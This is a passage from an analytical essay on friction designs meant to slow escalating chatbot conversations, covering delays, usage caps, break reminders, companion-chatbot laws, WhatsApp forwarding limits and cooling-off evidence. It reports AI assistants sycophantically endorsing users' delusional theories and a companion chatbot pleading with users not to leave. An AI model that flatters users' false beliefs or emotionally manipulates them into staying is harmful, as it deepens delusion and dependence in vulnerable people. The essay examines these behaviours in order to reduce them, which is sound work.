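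Requiring people to write down their own answer before the assistant replies can expose a mistake only if the two answers differ. In a delusional spiral they agree, so a user who writes out his theory and then sees the assistant endorse it may feel that two independent judges have reached the same conclusion.

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write short paragraphs under eight conditions: alone, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six chatbots that each made chatting take more effort in a different way.

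- One chatbot accepted only prompts of at least 20 words and gave replies about half as long as the prompt.
- Another asked users to draft their own answer before it replied.
- A third blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys near the corners of the keyboard.
- A fourth hid its reply again after every 15 seconds.
- A fifth wrote one sentence per turn.
- The last replied only with questions that challenged the user's premises.

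All six made the work slower and more frustrating than the ordinary chatbot did. The 20-word minimum more than doubled the average time, from 3.15 minutes to about six and a half. On average, people took longer with each of the six than they did writing without AI. One participant called supplying 100 words to get back 50 "not a good trade-off". Chen and Gero had also tried a long wait before each reply, but dropped it because it risked feeling punitive.

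People found ways around the obstacles. One padded prompts with repeated letters. Another reached the minimum length by pasting the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts. This would be a particular problem in an escalating conversation, because it would give the assistant even more of its own endorsements to stay consistent with.

With all six obstacles, participants felt more strongly that the writing was their own, and with most of them they remembered it better. These effects are useful when people write essays but might be harmful when they describe a conspiracy theory, because having to set it out at length in their own words may make them more attached to it. It could also make them less attached, since explaining a belief sometimes exposes gaps in it. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs, notes this possibility and therefore included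 a condition in which participants rated their belief before elaborating on it, to check whether the timing affected the measured change. Chen and Gero did not measure belief, so their experiment can't show which effect would be stronger in an escalating chat.

### A request to reconsider

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week Twitter trial of a prompt that asked people to reconsider offensive replies before posting them. Twitter enrolled 219,052 users, each when they tried to post such a reply in English. Half saw a screen that showed them their own text and asked whether they wanted to review it, with buttons to send, edit or delete it. The other half saw no prompt.

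The prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, while its total number of replies did not change significantly. When the prompt appeared, people sent 69% of the replies as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Of 100 revised replies that the researchers examined, 37 were less offensive than the originals and three were more offensive. The other 60 were just as offensive, in many cases because the user had changed nothing of substance or had put asterisks in a swear word. Altogether, people cancelled or toned down about one in six of the replies that triggered the prompt.

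The prompt became less effective with repetition, even though Twitter showed it to each user at most twice a day. People cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw it and a smaller share each time after that. Still, the prompt seems to have influenced what users wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer users wrote a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. Users who were often offensive reacted to their first prompt much as everyone else did.

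Conditions on Twitter were more favourable than those in an escalating chat. Outside raters judged 95% of a sample of the replies flagged by Twitter's software to be toxic, whereas most alarms about chatbot users would be false. People replying on Twitter also have an audience and usually a target whose reactions they can imagine, but a user alone with an assistant has neither. And the trial recorded what people posted, which may be poor evidence of whether they thought any better of the person they had been about to insult.

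Accuracy prompts are a related method, in which people consider whether a news story is true before they share it. Chen and Gero cite evidence that such prompts can improve the quality of the news people share. In the best-known study, *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (*Nature*, 2021), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues argue that people share some falsehoods because they are not thinking about accuracy. This explanation poorly fits someone preoccupied with proving a belief true.

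### The wait, the message and the way out

Twitter's control group saw no prompt, so the trial can't show whether the wording, the interruption or the delete button made the difference. Research on a smartphone app called one sec comes closer to an answer. People install it to cut down on their use of apps such as Instagram. Each time they try to open one of these apps, one sec shows a message, makes them wait briefly, and then lets them continue or back out.

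Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 of the app's users for six weeks. On average, users backed out of 36% of their attempts to open an app, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together, these changes cut actual openings by 57%. In a separate online experiment, the researchers offered 500 people social media videos and tested the delay, the message and the option to back out individually. The option to back out had the strongest effect. The delay also reduced viewing, but the message was not effective.

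The field results are large partly because the participants had installed an app to restrain themselves, and some might have cut down without it. The online experiment is more useful to a chatbot designer, because it suggests putting less work into a thoughtful message and more into an easy way to stop. Chatbots usually make continuing easier than stopping, with an empty box for the next message directly below each reply.

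In *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.3 million attempts to open apps by 1,039 existing users of the app one sec, who had used it for 13.4 weeks on average. The default wait before an app opened was six seconds, and 90% of users kept that setting for at least one app. Users backed out of 33% of attempts overall, but the share fell over time, steeply at first.

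Some of that decline is a success, since people reported that they had stopped opening apps mindlessly and now usually had a reason. The decline also came partly from people getting used to the delay. One user wrote, "I think my brain has gotten used to the waiting", and said the wait no longer stopped them as it had at first. *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, a study that used the iPhone's built-in features, likewise found that old patterns of use began to return after a few days.

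If the wait only removes absent-minded openings, as the favourable interpretation suggests, it works on acts that people don't much care about. The man at one in the morning has a reason for every message, so the wait may not stop his conversation from escalating.

### Friction in what the assistant writes

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to build friction into an assistant's replies instead of its interface. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) defines "positive friction" as deliberately slowing an interaction to get a better long-term result, even if the user finds this unwelcome. For example, an assistant booking a restaurant might ask a few more questions to avoid reserving a table the user doesn't want. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025) trains a model to notice when people working together hold conflicting beliefs about their task and prompt them to re-examine their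 assumptions in light of the evidence. The model can do this without taking a side. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) studies similar interventions in group tasks.

A well-timed question is much closer than a countdown to what a friend would do. But these systems detect disagreement between collaborators, and a user alone with a sycophantic assistant has no one who disagrees. To work in that case, the same method would have to treat long, untroubled agreement as a reason to step in.

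*Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026) proposes training models to use productive friction when the risk of error is high and to avoid unproductive friction, such as replies that contradict earlier parts of the dialogue. Avoiding contradictions makes sense when the assistant might otherwise forget which day the user wanted to book a table. But an assistant that has endorsed a user's delusion for an hour should contradict itself, so a model trained this way would need an exception for correcting its own mistakes.

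Very little of this research tests whether friction changes what people believe about the world. *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (Obiso, Lai and colleagues, 2025) defines friction as the resistance that new evidence meets from a person's existing beliefs, and uses it to predict how those beliefs change in conversation. But the beliefs concern a shared task, and people will usually give those up more easily than a theory about why their career has failed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used an online experiment with 214 people and interviews with 12 others to compare prompts about assumptions and what-if questions. It measured trust, overreliance and how critically people felt they had been thinking.

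In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a debunking dialogue with an AI assistant lowered belief in conspiracy theories about two recent shootings by about seven points out of 100, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. This is evidence for redirection, because the assistant offered counterarguments and did not slow anyone down.

### From impulsive acts to long conversations

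A short delay can help at some impulsive moments in an escalating conversation. The man might type a vicious message about his colleague that he would tone down ten seconds later, or keep going at four in the morning simply because the next reply has arrived.

But some participants in Moore and colleagues' study were deluded for weeks, which seriously damaged their relationships and careers, and a pause of a few seconds is trivial by comparison.

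Slowing people down in high-stakes work with AI is also not enough when the interface directs their attention to the wrong cue, according to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026). The paper recommends "calibrated friction", which increases with the risk of relying on an answer and prompts the user to inspect or verify it. In a delusional spiral, the misleading cue is the assistant's agreement. A pause would therefore be more useful if it included a warning that this agreement is weak evidence, like the warning that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

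As a rough estimate, if flagged chatbot users respond to a first prompt as Twitter users did, 11% would decide not to send the message. That would be about seven of the 63 people the detector rightly flagged and about 110 of the 999 it wrongly flagged, including some novelists at work on a book. The real figure for people in a spiral could easily be lower than seven, because they have put more into the conversation than most people put into an angry reply.

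### A design and its signs of failure

A slow reply may seem more considered than a fast one, so the delay should come before the user's message is sent. A ten-second delay is slightly longer than the default in the one sec app and much shorter than the waits that discouraged people on compar:IA. The notice should give the user a fact about the conversation, since general encouragement to reflect had no effect in the one sec experiment. The button for stopping should be the easiest to find. The numbers in this table are starting points for testing.

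| Part | Choice | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The assistant has endorsed the same unsupported claim in at least six of its last ten replies, and the user has been chatting for over an hour | Reviewers who read a sample of flagged chats find that most were not escalating |
| Delay | Ten seconds after the user presses "send", with the draft still on the screen | Nearly everyone sends the draft unchanged as soon as the time is up |
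| Wording | "This assistant has supported this idea in 8 of its last 10 replies. Assistants often agree with their users, so this is weak evidence that the idea is true." | Users ask the assistant to explain the notice away, and it does |
| Ways to continue | "Save my draft and stop for now", followed by "Edit" and "Send" | Few people stop, or those who stop resume minutes later in a new chat |
| Repetition | At most twice a day, with varied wording | By the fifth notice, hardly anyone stops or edits |

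As an exception, a message that mentions suicide or immediate danger should reach the assistant at once, because a delay would hold up any help it could offer.

The notice could also backfire with users who already suspect a cover-up. If the man believes powerful people are hiding the truth, and a warning appears just as he thinks he is getting close to it, he may take the warning as confirmation. Reviewers could look for this in the messages that follow a notice. If it happened often, plainer wording or no wording at all would be safer.

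Message counts could make a failing design look successful. About 9% of the people who noticed a delay in Tan and colleagues' experiment said they had changed how they wrote prompts, for example by putting more into each one. A user in a spiral could respond to the pause the same way, sending half as many messages, each three times as long. The company would record fewer messages even though the user was spending more time building the case for his belief.

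To find out whether the pause reduces escalation in belief, the company could leave a random share of flagged users without it and ask both groups some days later how sure they are of the claim. If the users who had the pause send fewer messages but are just as certain, it has not reduced that escalation. The company might still keep the pause for angry messages, where a few seconds' thought might change what people write.

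## Capping how much a person can send or how long they can talk

Unlike a ten-second pause, a usage cap limits the number of messages, recipients or minutes. A company can enforce it without reading what people write. Researchers have learned the most about caps in private messaging from WhatsApp, which has more than two billion users and restricted how widely people could forward messages.

### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

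In 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed roughly a dozen innocent people between May and 20 July (Poynter, 2018). The Indian government threatened to sue WhatsApp. The company could not find and delete the rumours because its encryption prevents even its own staff from reading messages, so it restricted forwarding instead.

WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a limit on forwarding a message of five chats at once in India and a looser limit elsewhere, which Poynter reported as 20. In India the company also removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos. In January 2019 it extended the five-chat limit worldwide. In April 2020, as rumours about the coronavirus spread, it limited "highly forwarded" messages, those that had already passed through more than five forwards, to one chat at a time.

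The app can recognise such a message without reading it. WABetaInfo, a site that follows changes to WhatsApp, explains that each message carries a hidden counter, which rises with every forward but does not record who sent it.

A WhatsApp group could hold 256 people at the time. The last column shows how many people one forward could reach if every receiving chat were a full group.

| Period | Chats per forward | Most people reached |
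|---|---|---|
| Original limit | 256 | 65,536 |
| July 2018, outside India | 20 | 5,120 |
| July 2018 in India, January 2019 worldwide | 5 | 1,280 |
| April 2020, highly forwarded messages only | 1 | 256 |

None of these limits restricts the total number of chats a user can forward a message to. A user who has forwarded a video to five chats can select it again and choose five more. The cap works mainly by making mass forwarding tedious. MacRumors pointed out in 2020 that mass forwarding was still possible but took much more repetitive manual effort.

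### The company's figures

WhatsApp (2020) reported that its earlier limits had cut forwarding by 25% worldwide. Two weeks after the one-chat limit began, it announced a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

These are large changes for such small obstacles, but we can't tell from them how many false rumours the limits stopped. The 25% includes jokes, prayers and useful advice, which the company can't separate from lies because the messages are encrypted. Both figures also compare one period with another, rather than people under a cap with similar people without one. WhatsApp had begun labelling forwarded messages shortly before the first limits, so the labels may account for some of the drop.

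Another weakness of the 70% figure is that it may include videos that kept circulating without the "forwarded" label. Fact-checkers told Poynter in 2018 that people in Brazil were saving images and videos to their phones and sending them as new messages, which removed the label. A video sent this way no longer counts as highly forwarded, however many people have already seen it.

### Simulating the limits

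Researchers outside WhatsApp could not lift the forwarding cap for some users and compare the results. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, released by Melo, Vieira and colleagues in September 2019, used a simulation instead.

1. They mapped a real network. Using open invitation links, they joined public political groups around elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Indian data covered 5,839 groups and 362,739 users. They linked two groups whenever the groups shared a member, and found that connected Indian groups were only about three links apart on average.
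2. They spread an imaginary message through the network like a disease. Each user was "susceptible" (had not seen the message), "exposed" (had received it but not shared it) or "infected" (was sharing it). One random user started out infected. Infected users could send the message to several groups at once, which exposed everyone in them, and each exposed user then had some chance of becoming infected too.
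3. They varied the forwarding limit (5, 20 or 256 groups) and how likely people were to share the message. In some runs they also gave the message a lifetime, after which it died out.

According to the paper's results, tighter limits slowed the message by about a factor of ten. Its conclusion gives a delay of up to a factor of a hundred compared with the original limit of 256.

In the basic version, the message always reached everyone because simulated users never lost interest and each run continued until all of them were infected. The runs that gave the message a limited lifetime are more informative. Under the five-group limit, a message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached nearly all of them. A delay therefore reduces the total spread only if the message dies out before it has reached everyone.

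In the real data, 80% of the images that appeared more than once lasted no longer than two days. But when the researchers based the simulation's pace on the timing of real posts in India, where some accounts seemed to be automated, 60% of users saw the message within 200 minutes, even with the limit of five.

The simulation covers public political groups, whereas most WhatsApp conversations are private. Fabrício Benevenuto, one of its creators, still considered the delay worthwhile, telling Poynter (2020) that it gives fact-checkers "more time to come up with a vaccine".

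### Evidence from real groups

False stories still spread quickly under the limits. In 2019 Brazil's education minister justified cutting university budgets by claiming that campuses were full of debauchery and naked people. Within 24 hours, circulation of old and misleading pictures of nude students rose by 950%, according to Poynter (2019), although the five-chat limit was already in force.

The workaround that fact-checkers noticed in 2018 also kept working. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) examined about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and found that users could easily get round the restrictions. Among duplicates of content that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times", 59% lacked the label. The one-chat limit depends on the same forwarding count, so it would probably not have applied to those copies.

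*Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) examined more than five million messages that 3,500 people in India had donated from their groups in 2023 and 2024. A professional fact-checker reviewed about 2,000 items that had been forwarded many times and marked misinformation, hate speech and propaganda. The researchers estimate that these harmful messages reached nearly twice as many people as harmless viral messages and about five times as many as ordinary ones. The second figure exaggerates the difference, because the fact-checker looked for harmful messages only among items that had already gone viral.

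Harmful content can evidently still spread more than harmless content under the limits. It might have spread much further without them, but Liu and colleagues had no uncapped network for comparison.

An experiment by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, bears more directly on belief. *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps Reduce...* describes a trial with more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group turned off the automatic download of photos, videos and audio, and agreed not to open them manually. Afterwards they remembered fewer of the false rumours that had circulated, by 0.38 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. They also remembered somewhat less true news.

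On average, the two groups did not differ in belief in the rumours or in polarisation. People who usually received political content several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while those who rarely received any became worse. The heavy users are more like someone in an escalating conversation, so their result is mildly encouraging. But it concerns rumours from other people, most of which a user could accept or ignore.

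### A cap when nothing is forwarded

The man who lost his promotion is alone with an assistant that repeats his idea in slightly different words with every reply. A cap can reduce these repetitions, just as WhatsApp's limits reduced forwards. If he receives 20 endorsements of his theory in a day instead of 200, he has less apparent evidence for it and less new material to build on.

The comparison fails on what happens during the delay, because forwarding limits slow an idea's spread between people, while a spiral deepens within one person. If someone doesn't bother to forward a rumour to a sixth group, its members may never hear it. But the man already holds the belief when a cap stops him at midnight, and he can get his reply the next day.

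Rumours also lose their news value, often within two days, and fact-checkers may be working on them by then. The man in the earlier worked example has a theory about why his career failed, which can interest him for months, and no fact-checker is investigating his employer. With a cap of five agreeing replies a day, he would still reach 54%, but not until the second night, unless something changed his mind first.

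A cap might still help, because it also gives him back some hours that he could spend asleep, at work or with the friend who knew the colleague. At two hours a day, Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT would have taken five months instead of three weeks, leaving more time for someone to notice or for Brooks to ask a second chatbot. Whether people would use the time this way is unknown, and someone with few friends could spend it reading about conspiracies elsewhere.

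Displacement, which means moving to another chat, account or service to avoid the friction, is also easier with chatbots. People who leave WhatsApp lose touch with everyone who stays, whereas chatbot users can open a rival service and continue within a minute. They would mainly lose the assistant's record of earlier conversations, much of which they can paste into the new service.

### Bing's turn limit

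In February 2023, Microsoft capped conversations with the chatbot in its Bing search engine. It had released a preview with no limit on conversation length, and some long conversations produced strange or rude replies. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one message and its reply. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context, which is the earlier text the model uses when writing each reply.

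Microsoft's data suggested that a cap would affect few people. The company reported that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Users still had little patience for such a strict cap and complained on social media. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that within a week the company raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day and promised longer chats. Further increases brought them to 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. Because Microsoft was improving the model over the same period and the cap applied to everyone, it's impossible to tell from this episode how much the cap itself improved the replies.

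Microsoft wanted to keep the model's output from going wrong, not to protect anyone's beliefs, but its cap would have sharply limited the conversations that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported harm. Those logs average roughly 10,300 turns per person, which would take nearly seven months at 50 turns a day and about ten weeks at 150. The manic user who allegedly received 1,460 replies from ChatGPT in 48 hours would have received 100 under the 50-turn limit.

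However, length is a poor way to single out escalating conversations. Suppose 0.07% of conversations were escalating, in line with OpenAI's estimate for users with signs of psychosis or mania, and all of them passed 50 messages. If 1% of all conversations are that long, a 50-message cap would interrupt about 13 ordinary conversations for each escalating one. The real ratio would be worse, since many of the conversations in Moore and colleagues' logs were short.

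### Character.AI's limits for minors

Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, capped chat time for users under 18 as a step toward banning them from open-ended chat. In October 2025 it announced that the ban would take effect by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planned to lower the limit. Teenagers could still use the characters to make things such as videos and stories. The company was facing lawsuits from families who blamed its chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. It apologised to its younger users for removing a key feature.

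Lowering the limit before the ban makes sense for a companion chatbot, because some users will feel that they are losing a friend, and a gradual loss gives them time to prepare. But the company applied the change to all minors, so there is no similar group that kept open-ended chat to compare them with. If teenagers' use of Character.AI fell to zero, that would show only that the ban had stopped them from using it. To find out whether they were better off, someone would have to ask them how they were and where else they were chatting.

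The rule also restricts people by age rather than by whether their conversations are escalating. It takes open-ended chat away from a 16-year-old who writes harmless fantasy stories, and it would not have helped Allan Brooks or Alex Taylor, who were both adults. It also depends on identifying who is under 18, so a teenager mistaken for an adult keeps unlimited access, and an adult mistaken for a teenager loses it.

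### Turns, minutes and resets

Bing limited the number of turns and reset the context, while Character.AI limited the number of minutes. Each cap hinders a different kind of ordinary work.

| Cap | What it restrains | An easy way round it | Ordinary use that suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | Rapid back-and-forth | Putting more into each message | Fixing a program or practising a language in many short exchanges |
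| Minutes | Use that takes over the day or night | Another account or service | Slow reading or typing, and long projects |
| Context reset | The influence of the assistant's earlier replies on its later ones | Pasting the old conversation into the new one | Editing a long document, since the user has to supply the background again |

A limit on turns is simple to explain, but turns vary widely in size. The man could use one to ask when a train leaves or to request a 3,000-word argument that his employer is part of a plot. A limit on minutes would catch 14-hour days more reliably, but it would also count time spent thinking. Someone who stops for five minutes to consider whether a reply is true would use as much of the allowance as someone who sends ten angry messages in that time, unless the clock runs only while the user is active.

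Both limits also apply regardless of what the assistant is writing. If it has finally begun to challenge the man's theory, a cap at the tenth turn cuts off the challenge just as it would have cut off agreement. Similarly, people in the Brazilian experiment who saw fewer rumours also saw less real news.

A context reset restricts the assistant more than the user. The man may keep talking, but the assistant no longer has an hour of its own endorsements to stay consistent with, which removes the flywheel effect that Mehta and colleagues found.

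*Learning through the Grapevine* (2018), a theoretical model of how people learn from messages that may change as they pass from person to person, offers some indirect support for keeping conversations short. In the model, limiting how many people each person sends a message to helps only when a platform can't limit how many times the message is passed on. A long chat resembles a long chain, because each reply builds on the last. By analogy, it would be better to keep each conversation short and let people start as many as they like than to let one run on and ration the total. The analogy is loose, because separate chats with the same model are not independent sources.

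More fundamentally, a reset clears the assistant's context without changing what the user believes. The sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation misled users without any memory of its own replies, because it only had to support the opinion they had just voiced. If the man opens the new chat by saying that a secret group is running his company, an assistant inclined to agree can start reinforcing that belief again.

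The user can also carry the old conversation into a new one, as one participant in Moore and colleagues' study did by pasting the same message into each new chat. Software can do this by accident if the assistant keeps a memory of earlier chats or summarises a long conversation to save space. A line such as "the user has uncovered evidence of a plot" would then bring the delusion into the new context as an established fact.

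A partial reset might avoid some of this while sparing people with long tasks. The system would keep the user's files, instructions and own words, such as a novelist's manuscript or a programmer's code, but remove the assistant's earlier judgements about whether the claim is true. The man would keep his account of what happened at work, and the assistant would have to assess his whole theory at once, as Gemini did when Brooks described his discovery to it. Separating judgements from the rest of a conversation would be difficult, and a designer would need to test whether the new replies were any less agreeable. If they weren't, the man would get what looked like a second opinion in his favour.

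## Interrupting with break reminders and cooling-off periods

A break interrupts someone's use of an assistant but, unlike a cap, doesn't limit the total. ChatGPT and Claude rely almost entirely on break reminders, but the most encouraging evidence is for cooling-off periods, which impose a wait, and especially for those that apply to buying a gun. Evidence for cooling-off periods doesn't carry over to reminders, because the people who most need to stop are probably the quickest to dismiss a notice.

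### Reminders in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. In the pop-up pictured in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI tells users they have been chatting a while and asks, "is this a good time for a break?" The two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither is labelled as a way to stop, although the option to back out worked best in the one sec experiment.

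OpenAI's break reminders appear during long sessions. OpenAI did not announce how long a session must be, and said it would keep adjusting when the reminders appear. Its announcement describes tools for detecting distress as separate work, so nothing suggests that the reminders depend on what the user is talking about. A programmer fixing a bug would presumably get the same reminder as someone who believes he is uncovering a conspiracy.

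OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced in July that teenagers would get more frequent reminders after extended use, again without giving an interval. The following month, OpenAI included these reminders in a separate version of ChatGPT for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the notices also remind teenagers that they are interacting with AI. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also set quiet hours, which apply at set times regardless of what is happening in the conversation.

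Anthropic lets adults choose their own interruptions. Its *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) announced Reflect, a dashboard launched in July 2026 that summarises the topics a person has discussed with Claude and when they use it most. It also includes questions, such as what the user would like to keep doing without Claude. Users can schedule a break reminder or quiet hours from the dashboard. The reminder appears once their total time that day reaches an amount they have chosen, and they can stop, snooze it or carry on (Anthropic, *Set break reminders and quiet hours*). Someone who opens Claude during quiet hours sees a notice and can click "Continue".

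Total daily use is a better trigger for break reminders than the length of a single session, since some participants in Moore and colleagues' study spread tens of thousands of messages across hundreds of conversations. But Claude's reminder appears only for people who have switched it on, and someone convinced that he is close to exposing a conspiracy has little reason to do so.

The dashboard has a similar limitation. Claude creates the summary only when the user opens the page, and Anthropic keeps distressing topics from appearing first and never gives counts or percentages for them. This is tactful, but a count might be what a person needs to see, because they may not have noticed that they discussed a topic on 19 of the last 21 days.

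None of these announcements reports how many people stop when a reminder appears, or whether stopping helps them. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised to measure and publish what it learns.

### Reminders required by law

Three jurisdictions now require periodic notices, mainly from companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. New York's rule is a single sentence in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), and Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* sets out the penalties. China's measures on human-like AI services, issued in April 2026, took effect on 15 July.

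| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must get the notice | Users the company knows are minors | All users | All users |
| When | At least every three hours of continuing use | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours of continuing use | After every two hours of continuous use |
| What it must convey | Take a break; the chatbot is not human | The user is not communicating with a human | Pay attention to how long you have been using the service |
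| Penalty | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual losses if greater | Up to $15,000 a day, sought by the attorney general | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) in the most serious cases |

Summaries of these laws sometimes get them wrong. New York's section does not mention breaks. It also does not require a statement that the companion cannot feel emotion, although some descriptions of the law say it does. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents China's two-hour reminder as a duty toward users who show signs of dependence. But City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation, applies it to every user. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reads the rule the same way.

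When users show signs of dependence, providers in China must show them a different notice, a prominent pop-up explaining that an AI generated the content. They must also let users leave easily and may not keep them talking after they ask to go. California also requires a notice referring users to crisis services when they express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, however long the conversation has lasted.

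That last duty matters because a break reminder will achieve little if the chatbot's next message is a plea to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Depending on the condition, the chatbot either let them go or answered with a plea such as "Please don't leave, I need you!"

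The laws are poorly suited to escalating conversations. Suppose the man who lost his promotion talks to a companion chatbot from one in the morning until four. A three-hour reminder would reach him as he was going to bed, and China's two-hour reminder would reach him at three. Allan Brooks, who spent 14 hours a day on ChatGPT, could have received four reminders a day on a three-hour schedule or seven on a two-hour one. But ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant. China's measures exempt question-answering services and work assistants that don't involve ongoing emotional interaction, and it is unclear how regulators would classify an assistant that a user gradually starts to confide in.

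Little is known yet about how the Chinese reminder affects users. Just Security reports that the two largest assistants, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their user-built personas around the day the rule took effect but kept their general assistant features. Many people therefore lost their companions instead of getting a reminder every two hours.

### The dispute over "not a human" notices

Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argued in February 2026 that notices like New York's may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their case. People attached to a chatbot generally know it is a machine, and several studies have found that knowing this does not prevent the attachment. Some confide in a chatbot because a machine will not judge them or gossip. Reminding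 them that it is a machine could therefore encourage them to confide more, which tends to deepen attachment.

They also worry that a lonely person may find it painful to be reminded that their only confidant isn't human. In the worst case, Campos-Castillo warns, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality, a wish that appeared in the last message of one young person who died. In an interview with Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*, Campos-Castillo called for research into the wording and timing of reminders, and did not rule out using ones that researchers have tested.

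Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the law, had already responded to the point that users know they are talking to a machine. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he argues that people know this but still start to treat the chatbot as a person, and that the reminder interrupts this process. His argument is reasonable, since someone can know a fact without having it in mind during a late-night conversation.

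Some evidence also goes against the claim about confiding. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people revealed slightly more when researchers presented a chatbot as human, even if they suspected it wasn't. *CompanionSim* (2026) links a chatbot's disclaimers about being an AI to slightly lower trust, but this is a correlation in research built on synthetic data. Neither result shows how seeing the same notice many times affects someone who has relied on a companion for a year.

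The critics have shown that the notices' benefit is unproven, but not that the notices cause harm. The risk of suicide is a serious reason to withhold the notice from someone in distress, although no one can tell from a single message how common that danger is.

For most of the beliefs considered here, though, the notice doesn't correct the user's mistake. The man knows he is talking to software, but he treats its agreement as evidence, and a reminder that it is a machine could even make the agreement seem more impartial. The notice is more relevant to someone who believes the chatbot is conscious, a common theme in Moore and colleagues' logs. Even then, an official denial every three hours could backfire if the user suspects a cover-up.

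Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends restricting designs that foster dependence, including "prolonged emotional looping". Such restrictions would deal with the assistant's part in the problem without relying on the user to notice a pop-up.

### How often people stop when they don't have to

Online gambling provides some of the best field data on dismissible notices. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a website that began showing slot-machine players a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive games. They compared 400,000 playing sessions from before the change with 400,000 from after it. Nine times as many players stopped at the thousandth game after the pop-up was introduced, but those who stopped were only about 1% of the players who saw it.

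Auer and Griffiths (2015) then tested a longer message, which added that few people play so many games, that playing longer does not improve the chance of winning, and that a break often helps. About 1.4% of players stopped, roughly twice the share who did after the plain version. Relevant facts seem to help, but very few players stopped after either message. At the higher rate, a reminder would stop about one of the 63 people the detector correctly flagged in the earlier example.

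Warning labels have a similar record. News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* cites a 2017 review of 66 studies of labels on products such as cigarettes and alcohol. People noticed and understood the warnings, but there was less evidence that they used the products less.

TikTok's own test of a screen-time tool was even less encouraging. In 2023 the app gave teenagers a default daily limit of 60 minutes, which they could pass by entering a code. NPR reported in October 2024, citing improperly redacted court documents, that the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

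In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some of roughly 2,000 participants an app for setting daily time limits on their own phones. Those participants used social media and other tempting apps for 22 minutes less per day, a fall of 16%. Many could override a limit, but often only after a delay. This supports Anthropic's decision to let people choose their own reminder, at least for those who already think they use Claude too much. It also suggests that Anthropic could improve the reminder by letting users decide in advance how long they must wait before overriding it.

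Users could set such a limit in advance, while they are well. A person who has recovered from a delusional spiral, for example, might choose a lock that takes effect after two hours and lasts until morning. The company would not need a detector, and the user would have agreed to the interruption.

### Enforced waits

The best-known study of a compulsory wait is *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, by Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017). Some US states make buyers wait several days to receive a handgun after starting to buy it. The researchers used every change in these state laws from 1970 to 2014 to compare gun deaths with and without a wait. They estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by about 17%. Their estimates of the reduction in gun suicides ranged from 7% to 11%, depending on which other factors they allowed for.

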